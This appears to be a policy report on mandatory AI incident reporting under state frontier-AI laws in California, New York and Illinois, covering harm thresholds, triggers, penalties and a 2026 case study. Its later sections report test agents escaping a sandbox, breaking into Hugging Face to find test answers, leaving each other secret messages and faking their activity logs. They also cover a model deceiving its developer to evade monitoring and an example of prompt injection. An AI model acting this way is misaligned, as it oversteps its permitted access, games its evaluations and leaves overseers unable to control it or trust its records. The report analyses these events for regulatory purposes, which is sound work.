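# Mandatory AI incident reporting: harm thresholds, reporting triggers and vendor notification terms

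## What an AI incident report is and what a reporting rule must decide

An AI incident report is a formal notice, usually sent by a company to a public authority, that an AI system has caused harm or could have done so. Incident reporting is long established in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and governments have recently begun to extend it to AI. A report can be short. California's reporting mechanism asks for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of its own model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state code. The company that built the model is required to file, and members of the public can also submit reports. Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, which offers developers a confidential channel on its web page for the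 California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

Slides from a May 2026 workshop, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, distinguish incident reporting from information sharing and incident response (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it. An incident report goes one way, from industry to an authority, after the event and within a fixed time. The slides warn policymakers against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the capacity to respond.

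Three American states have passed laws imposing such duties on developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it on 27 March 2026 to align it with California's law; the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, but that duty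 had not been implemented by November 2025, the date of the survey in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which also lists mandates in China and South Korea. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary guidance, which NIST and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026 (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). A White House task force has also declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

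### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm, such as when an AI tool accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them.

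A developer, such as Anthropic, is the company that trains a model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, or offers it to others, without having built the underlying model. A hospital that uses a bought-in model to draft discharge notes is a deployer. A vendor supplies the model or product under a contract, such as the software firm that sold the hospital its drafting tool, whether or not that firm trained the model. The New York act, however, uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party, so in its language it is often the developer that deploys.

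The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text on the New York State Senate site, that total includes later modifications as well as the original training run, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune would qualify, at 1.1 × 10^26. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The laws call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

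Loss of control means a model acting outside the limits its developer or user set, as when an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) makes payments nobody authorised. New York's act uses the phrase without defining it. The October federal guidance comes closest to an official definition, describing a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

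There is no generally accepted definition of "AI incident". Wei and Heim found no consensus as of July 2025, and they did not present their own working definition, which covers harm events and near misses, as ideal. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* proposed, on NIST's behalf, dividing the field into attacks on AI systems and harms from the misuse or malfunction of AI. Participants at the associated workshop were still discussing the need for consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

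The disagreement changes what gets reported. Suppose a customer-service agent reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and then hands over customer records. Raunak and Cihon list this technique, prompt injection, among attacks on AI, so they would class it as a cybersecurity incident. Under the October guidance, it would not be a control incident, because an adversary directed the agent. Wei and Heim exclude compromises by outsiders from their study. A frontier developer in New York would very probably not have to report it, since nobody was injured.

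Counts of incidents also vary, partly for this reason. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga says four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. His own tally, which adds other documented cases, is more than 80.

### What the reports are for

The most urgent purpose of incident reporting is emergency response. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and New York give the developer 24 hours to notify a police force or public safety agency, and Illinois does the same (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The notice is useful only if it arrives while the recipient can still act on the danger.

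Learning from incidents can take longer. Engineers who find out how one agent escaped its test environment can check their own systems for the same gap, and a regulator with fifty such reports can see which safeguards fail most often. The standard example is aviation, where pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. Wei and Heim credit the system with revealing safety information that no other source had.

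Reports also support enforcement. Authorities can investigate, demand corrections or impose penalties, and the prospect of this may make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of American data-breach laws, which found that a duty to notify state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The study did not directly observe why complaints fell, but the duty may have deterred unsafe practices.

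Enforcement and learning are conflicting goals for an incident reporting system. A company that expects a fine has good reason to write as little as possible, and Hoefer points out that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

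The last purpose of incident reporting is to inform future law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Incident reports give them evidence in the meantime. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent starts a year later and can include recommended changes to the act.

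### The choices every rule makes

Wei and Heim offer the most systematic account of how such rules differ. They reviewed the literature on AI governance and on incident reporting in nine American industries where reporting is established: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From this literature they drew seven design dimensions. They then classified selected reporting systems from the nine industries by those dimensions and looked for common practice.

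The dimensions are the policy goal, the parties that submit and receive reports, the type of incident (safety, security or rights), the level of risk materialisation, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, the anonymity of the reporter, and what the recipient does afterwards. The level of risk materialisation runs from a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, through a situation, in which the flaw meets the outside world, to a near miss and finally a harm event. For example, a model's tendency to work around access restrictions is a hazard, and connecting that model to the live internet creates a situation.

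The framework lists options but does not establish that any of them works for AI. Its cases are American, and Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis. It also has no dimension for timing, which every reporting statute must address. Legislators writing a rule must decide who has to report, which events are covered, how severe they must be, how soon and to whom reports are due, and who may read them.

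A reporting rule must decide who reports, which depends on who knows about the incident. The developer can see what its model did, but a deployer or an injured person may be the first to see the harm. Pesticide incidents present the same difficulty, and their reporting network includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the federal regulator, mostly through one system, but at least ten others also contribute reports (Wei and Heim, 2025). The state AI laws bind only frontier developers, and California only encourages them to report incidents with less powerful models.

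A reporting rule may invite reports of anything suspicious, list the reportable types of event, or define them by outcome, by system behaviour or by breach of procedure. Under any of these methods, loose wording can leave incidents unreported. For example, some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

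The severity threshold in a reporting rule determines how many reports the agency receives. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, which nobody has yet shown, a rule limited to major harm would miss almost all of them. A rule with no minimum severity could overwhelm the agency with reports of little use.

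Authorities want to hear about an incident immediately, but companies want time to find out what happened. One compromise is to require a brief first notice and allow later amendments. California and New York both let a developer amend its report. The first notice is due within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Who receives the reports affects how candid they are. NASA runs the aviation system, and because it does not regulate airlines, pilots have less to fear from it. But when the railway regulator copied this arrangement, also with NASA as administrator, only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined. Of the three states, California chose its disaster agency as the recipient, New York chose an office within its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois chose both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Because every report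 in Illinois goes directly to an enforcement official, developers there may be more guarded.

The last choice is who can read the reports. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws but let officials share them with other parts of government. Confidentiality may encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from legal discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. But confidentiality also means that deployers and outside researchers, who might learn from an incident, see only the yearly summary.

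### Harm triggers and precursor triggers

Suppose an AI agent, working without supervision, breaks into a hospital's pharmacy system, reads some files, changes nothing and injures nobody. Now suppose the same agent gets in the same way but alters a dose, and the error injures a patient.

Under a harm trigger, the duty to report begins only once a specified harm has happened, so the hospital or developer would have to report the altered dose but not the harmless break-in. A precursor trigger covers both, because the break-in itself shows raised risk. The argument for a precursor trigger is that the two events have the same cause and may differ by little more than luck.

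Harm triggers still have practical advantages. An injury leaves a patient and a medical record, so an outsider can check whether it occurred. Often only the company that would have to report a harmless break-in knows about it. Someone must also judge how much risk the break-in revealed, and two honest companies could judge this differently.

The type of trigger is separate from the severity threshold. American hospitals must report severe incidents, which is a harm trigger with a threshold that a single patient can meet. A precursor trigger can be far harder to meet. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in New York's act require actual harm. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries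 or over $1 billion in property damage. The harmless pharmacy break-in would almost certainly fall outside all four.

Break-ins without injury have already happened. About half of the roughly 30 disclosed agent actions in 2026 reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The October federal guidance addresses such events. It defines a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and it asks developers to voluntarily report both incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency.

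## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

The state laws are binding, unlike the October federal guidance, but they cover far fewer events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same list in the same words. An event qualifies if:

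- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to elicit that behaviour.

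One injury is enough to make a weights theft or a loss of control reportable, and the deception provision requires no injury at all. It is often said that developers must report only incidents with more than 50 deaths, but that is wrong. The number 50 comes from the definition of catastrophic risk, where it covers serious injuries as well as deaths. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, leaves out injuries when it describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

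If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, none of the three laws would require an incident report. Other summaries omit the injury requirement, which makes the laws look broader than they are. An online explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, lists "unauthorized transfer/modification of the weights" as reportable, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives "loss of control or malicious misuse" as examples of a qualifying incident.

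### Which developers have to report

Every frontier developer must report, whatever its size. The threshold for being one is 10^26 operations of training compute. McDermott points out in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that this matches the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

The New York and Illinois acts place the duty to report on "a frontier developer", regardless of revenue. Revenue matters for other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and for fines. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a qualifying model must report its incidents, but none of the three acts sets a penalty if it does not. Some summaries wrongly add a revenue test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describe the New York and Illinois laws, respectively, as applying to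 companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The compute test leaves some cases unclear. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But it must report only incidents involving a frontier model, which the acts define as a model that "was trained" with more than that amount. Read literally, this means a developer does not have to report a model that escapes its control 60% of the way through training, if the run has not yet passed 10^26 operations.

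If a firm spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning an openly available model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the result counts as a frontier model because the total includes the original training run. The firm itself is very probably not a frontier developer in California and New York, where the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the qualifying amount of compute. Illinois omits those words and covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. This most naturally means the same thing, but it gives the firm a less certain defence. None of the acts explains how to count a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one.

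Frontier developers also don't have to report incidents with their smaller models. California and Illinois encourage them to do so, but New York's act does not. Deployers have no reporting duty under these laws, so a hospital whose purchased model injures a patient need not tell the state AI office. The developer must report the injury only if it learns of it and the event meets the definition of a reportable incident.

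New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. California and Illinois set no such limits on incident reporting.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and an event has to satisfy every part of that term's definition.

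The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but none of the acts defines these words. "Foreseeable" presumably means that a reasonable developer could have anticipated the danger, as in negligence law, and "material" presumably means that the danger was large enough to affect a sensible decision.

The risk must also arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage covers poorly guarded weights, use covers a company's work with its own unreleased models, and deployment covers what customers do after release. The developer's activity need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so a human attacker can share the responsibility.

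The harm at stake must be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or property losses above $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count towards the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The casualty threshold changed during drafting, and an earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it as more than 100 deaths.

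Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen data or cryptocurrency may count. A fall in a company's share price does not, because all three acts exclude lost equity value. The acts leave unclear whether lost sales, ransom payments or the cost of rebuilding computer systems count as damage to property. These could make up most of the losses from a large cyberattack, so counting them could push the total past $1 billion.

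All of this harm must come from "a single incident", but the laws do not define where one incident ends and the next begins. If an agent defrauded 2,000 people of $600,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion, a regulator could call this one incident because one agent ran one scheme. The developer could reply that each fraud was a separate incident, with its own victim and loss.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

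- **Weapons.** The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Autonomous crime.** With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- **Evasion.** The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

These categories leave out some very harmful events. Help from a model counts only if it is help with a listed type of weapon. A criminal gang might use a frontier model to write malware, choose every target itself and do $3 billion of damage. That event probably would not involve a catastrophic risk, because there is no listed type of weapon, humans are supervising the attack, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. The definition also excludes ordinary errors. If 60 patients died because a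 hospital chain trusted a model's mistaken dosing advice, the model would have committed no listed crime and escaped no one's control.

The crime category is difficult to apply to a machine because murder and theft depend partly on the offender's intent, while the acts refer only to "conduct". A developer could argue that a model has no intentions and so can never meet the test. That argument is unlikely to succeed because it would leave most of the category without effect, but it is still unclear how investigators would distinguish an AI's "theft" from a mistaken transfer. The acts also do not define "cyberattack" or "meaningful" oversight, and it is not clear whether one employee glancing at the logs of a thousand agents is enough to take an event out of this category.

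The definition has three explicit exclusions. The first is information that was already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's instructions for making a toxin by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. It does not cover the activity of state or foreign governments. The third is harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

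The exclusions apply only to catastrophic risk. The provisions on weights theft and loss of control do not use that term, so developers would have to report a single injury from a loss of control even if it happened during a lawful federal operation. Separately, California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

### Incidents that need one death or injury

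The weights and loss-of-control provisions both require "death or bodily injury", while the catastrophic-risk definition refers to "serious injury" and the 24-hour emergency deadline to "serious physical injury". The acts define none of these terms, but the difference in wording suggests that a minor bodily injury, such as a burnt hand, is enough for the first two provisions. Property damage is not enough for either, so an agent that escaped its user's control and erased $400 million worth of data without injuring anyone would not trigger a report unless it had also deceived its developer.

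The weights provision covers three acts: gaining unauthorised access to the weights, altering them and copying them out. The injury requirement appears to apply to all three, so access or alteration without injury would not be reportable under this provision. Grammatically, the three acts share one object, "the model weights", and the injury clause follows that object. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

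SB 53 defines the same term a second time in its whistleblower protections, which are in the state's Labor Code. That definition also covers weights theft that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and it applies to any foundation model. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* quotes this wider version, which a reader could easily mistake for the reporting rule. The wider version helps determine which employees are protected, namely those whose jobs involve the risk of such incidents. Because the legislature included property loss there and omitted it from the reporting definition, a court would probably conclude that it meant to keep property loss out of the reporting duty.

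The phrase "results in" is harder to interpret. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in January and strip out its safeguards. In October, a buyer uses the stolen model to make a poison, and one person falls ill. The theft arguably resulted in bodily injury, because the illness would not have happened in that way without it, and the act sets no time limit on the connection. But the theft was not a critical safety incident until October, when authorities could do much less to recover the weights. The developer might never learn that the poisoner used its model. Whether the theft "resulted in" the harm is less certain when the link is weaker, as when a theft distracts security staff who then miss an unrelated attack on a hospital.

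The loss-of-control provision has the same injury requirement but uses the word "causing". None of the acts defines "loss of control". The closest wording is the evasion category of catastrophic risk, in which a model evades "the control of its frontier developer or user". If the two mean the same thing, the model must have done something to escape its limits. If loss of control is broader, it could also include a case where engineers can't stop a model because their own shutdown system fails. Neither reading easily covers a model that injures someone while doing exactly what its user asked, or while making a mistake within its permitted task.

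### Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised

The second item in the statutory list, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", is perhaps the least clear. It is unclear whether this provision applies only after more than 50 people have actually been killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property has been lost.

Suppose a frontier model gives a terrorist group expert help with a nerve agent, and the group releases the agent in an almost empty railway station, killing three people. On the narrow reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the risk was of more than 50 casualties and that did not happen. On the broad reading, the danger described in the definition has become real, and the three deaths are harm that resulted from it.

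The broad reading has some support in the text. The provision refers to "harm" without giving an amount, and the legislature could easily have repeated the number if it wanted one. SB 53 also contains an instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include promptly informing public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". New York's amending act and the Illinois act have identical definitions but lack that instruction, so courts there would have one less reason to choose the broad reading.

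The narrow reading is still more natural, because the acts define a catastrophic risk by the outcome that might occur, and in ordinary usage a risk materialises when that outcome occurs. The narrow reading also fits the rest of the list. If harm of any size were enough whenever a model's conduct carried a catastrophic risk, many loss-of-control injuries would already be reportable under this provision, and the legislature would have had less need for a separate provision covering them.

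The choice of reading matters most for attacks that people carry out with a model's help. A separate provision requires developers to report a loss of control that injures one person. The railway station attack involved no loss of control and no theft of weights, so under the narrow reading the developer would have no duty to report it, even if its engineers knew which conversations had helped the attackers. Careful lawyers would presumably advise reporting it anyway, since an unnecessary report would hurt the developer much less than wrongly failing to file one.

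The word "foreseeable" creates another gap. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have anticipated was not the materialisation of a catastrophic risk and falls outside the provision. Regulators might most want to learn about these unexpected failures. The developer would still have to report such a disaster if it involved a loss of control and hurt someone.

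### Deception without harm

The deception provision is the only precursor trigger in the list, and the facts must meet five conditions.

A frontier model must have used deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. An agent that openly ignores an instruction and truthfully records doing so has not deceived anyone. Lying to a customer or a website operator is not enough, nor is tricking a bank's fraud filter, even if the bank is a customer of the developer.

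The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers regularly run tests meant to elicit deception, and this exception means they need not report each time a model deceives in one. Deception during other tests can still be reportable, such as when a model fakes its results on an ordinary coding benchmark to hide a forbidden action.

Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to assess. The acts do not give a baseline, so the increase could be measured against the developer's last risk assessment, an earlier model or the situation before the incident. Evidence that a model can defeat its monitors might be reportable if the model could also help make a biological weapon, but might not be if its abilities were modest.

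The developer is the first to judge whether an incident made its model materially more likely to contribute to a catastrophe, and outsiders will often have no means of checking that judgement. Companies will be reluctant to report, because doing so in effect means telling the state that this happened. The acts also leave them considerable room to conclude in good faith that they need not report.

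Large frontier developers have another duty that could reveal such hazards. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. The state would learn of a hazard this way only if the company had assessed it.

### How the three texts differ

California's SB 53 was the template for the New York and Illinois laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two states' laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine found that it closely tracks their definitions and thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three. Gluck's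 *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's bill originally differed from California's, and that the governor's amendments brought it closer but left some differences.

The state texts define reportable events using the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, word for word, apart from the way New York writes its numbers. They differ in the provisions around those definitions.

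| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | Same words | Same words |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage; three kinds of conduct; three exclusions | Same words | Same words |
| Lost equity value | Not property damage | Same rule | Same rule |
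| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Same words | Same words |
| Frontier developer | Person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and has used or "intends to use" the qualifying compute | Same words | Person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the qualifying compute; no reference to intention |
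| "Person" | No definition in the act | Individuals and nongovernmental organisations | Same as New York |
| Access that does not count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same words | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating it |
| Geographic limit on incident reporting | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None |
| Named exemptions | None | Accredited colleges and universities doing AI research; Empire AI | None |
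| Incidents with less powerful models | Reporting encouraged | No provision | Reporting encouraged |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Reporting duty in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's extra word, "researching", probably has little effect on incident reports, because the definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on deployment. It mainly spares developers from publishing a transparency report when they give a model to outside researchers. The definition of "person" could matter more, because New York and Illinois limit it to nongovernmental organisations, so a state or national laboratory that trained a frontier model would not have to report there. California's act leaves it unclear whether such a laboratory would have to report.

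The three states also differ in how their rules can change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The review does not have to cover the definitions of critical safety incident or catastrophic risk, so it could lead to changes in who must report without changing what they report. New York gave its AI office power to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements, such as information about the aftermath of an incident. The office could therefore require more reporting without a new statute, though it probably could not rewrite a definition that the legislature enacted. Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend changes in a yearly report, first due by 1 January 2029.

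All three laws let developers satisfy their state reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The state must first designate the standard, and the developer must then declare that it will comply. After that, breaking the federal standard also violates the state act. New York requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. Illinois accepts only a standard that also requires independent audits.

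A designated standard can be a "guidance document", so a state could in theory make voluntary federal guidance a binding option. The October guidance would be a poor candidate because it leaves out incidents that an adversary directs, and the state laws cover some of those, such as a theft of model weights that results in injury.

Because the definitions match, a developer can use one internal test to decide what to report in all three states, then follow the strictest deadline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to do something similar by complying with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. It also notes that a draft bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would make the states' template federal law and override other state laws. If Congress adopted the definitions unchanged, the gaps in them would apply nationwide.

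### Penalties

Only large frontier developers face fines, and only a state attorney general can bring a case. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the version an Assembly committee approved earlier. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

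The fines are small for the companies that can face them. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest, whose revenue is just above $500 million. The acts do not specify whether a report that is ten days late is one violation or ten. It is probably one, since New York and Illinois set a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement about the company, but not for filing an incident report late. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

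A large developer can be fined for failing to submit a required report, for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or for not following its own published safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to report every theft of model weights could therefore be fined for not reporting one, even if the theft injured nobody and was not reportable under the statutory definition. However, companies write their own frameworks and can leave such promises out.

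Employees are another source of information about unreported incidents. The California and Illinois acts protect some of them from retaliation, but New York's amended act does not. In California, the penalty for breaking those protections is $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls "meagre" compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations. Employees who sue successfully under SB 53 can also recover attorney's fees.

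### When the duties begin

California's reporting duty has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened a registration portal, and large frontier developers must register by that date, according to The Paypers. A new body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will run the system.

Section 99 of the enacted Illinois law puts the whole act into force on 1 January 2027, and a later date applies only where a section sets one. Among secondary sources, MS Law Group wrote that the law would take effect on that date "with most operational requirements kicking in by 2028", while The Paypers and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) give the date without that qualification.

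Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, because the section on those incidents sets no later date. The same applies to transparency reports for new models, summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on misleading statements. The act expressly requires disclosure statements from that day. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor each year from that date, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

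For one year, Illinois will require large developers to report incidents without requiring a framework that explains how they identify them. This should make little difference to companies also covered by California's law, which already requires a framework.

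## How the 2026 incidents measured against the state definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. California's reporting duty had been in force for about six months, and state officials concluded that the intrusion fell below its threshold. Because New York and Illinois use the same definition, an identical intrusion after 1 January 2027 should also fall below the threshold in those states.

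### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using AI agents to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a test environment with no internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have instructed them to do so. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part.

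In July, Arnold and Llerena described limited monetary harm and no physical injury. It was still unclear then whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and shut it down on its own. It announced the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, although Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. A spokesperson said in July that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

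Fuller accounts came in late August. OpenAI released its internal investigation on 26 August, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack*. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate report after OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, both of which matter for the legal question. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

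### What California officials said

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for lawmakers to widen SB 53, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported.

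In the remarks that Mission Local quotes, neither Snow nor the spokesperson identified which part of the definition the intrusion failed to meet. Snow spoke about two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their findings. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and a judge would then interpret the definition independently. The official position is therefore a good guide to how California is applying the law now, but it does not settle whether the intrusion met the definition.

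### The intrusion under the four provisions

**Loss of control.** This provision fits the facts best. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection has described the agent as having "escaped its testing environment", which would probably meet any definition of loss of control. But the provision covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", so it excludes the intrusion regardless of how many agents took part or how much Hugging Face spent on cleanup.

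**Model weights.** Public accounts do not suggest that the agents copied or altered a frontier model's weights at Hugging Face. The attorney general alleges that, in a separate attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Those systems could conceivably include stored weights, but the access would still have to result in "death or bodily injury", and that requirement rules it out too.

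**Catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct matches two of the three kinds in the definition, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far too small. Nobody has suggested that it approached 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, so on the narrow reading of "materialization", no catastrophic risk materialized.

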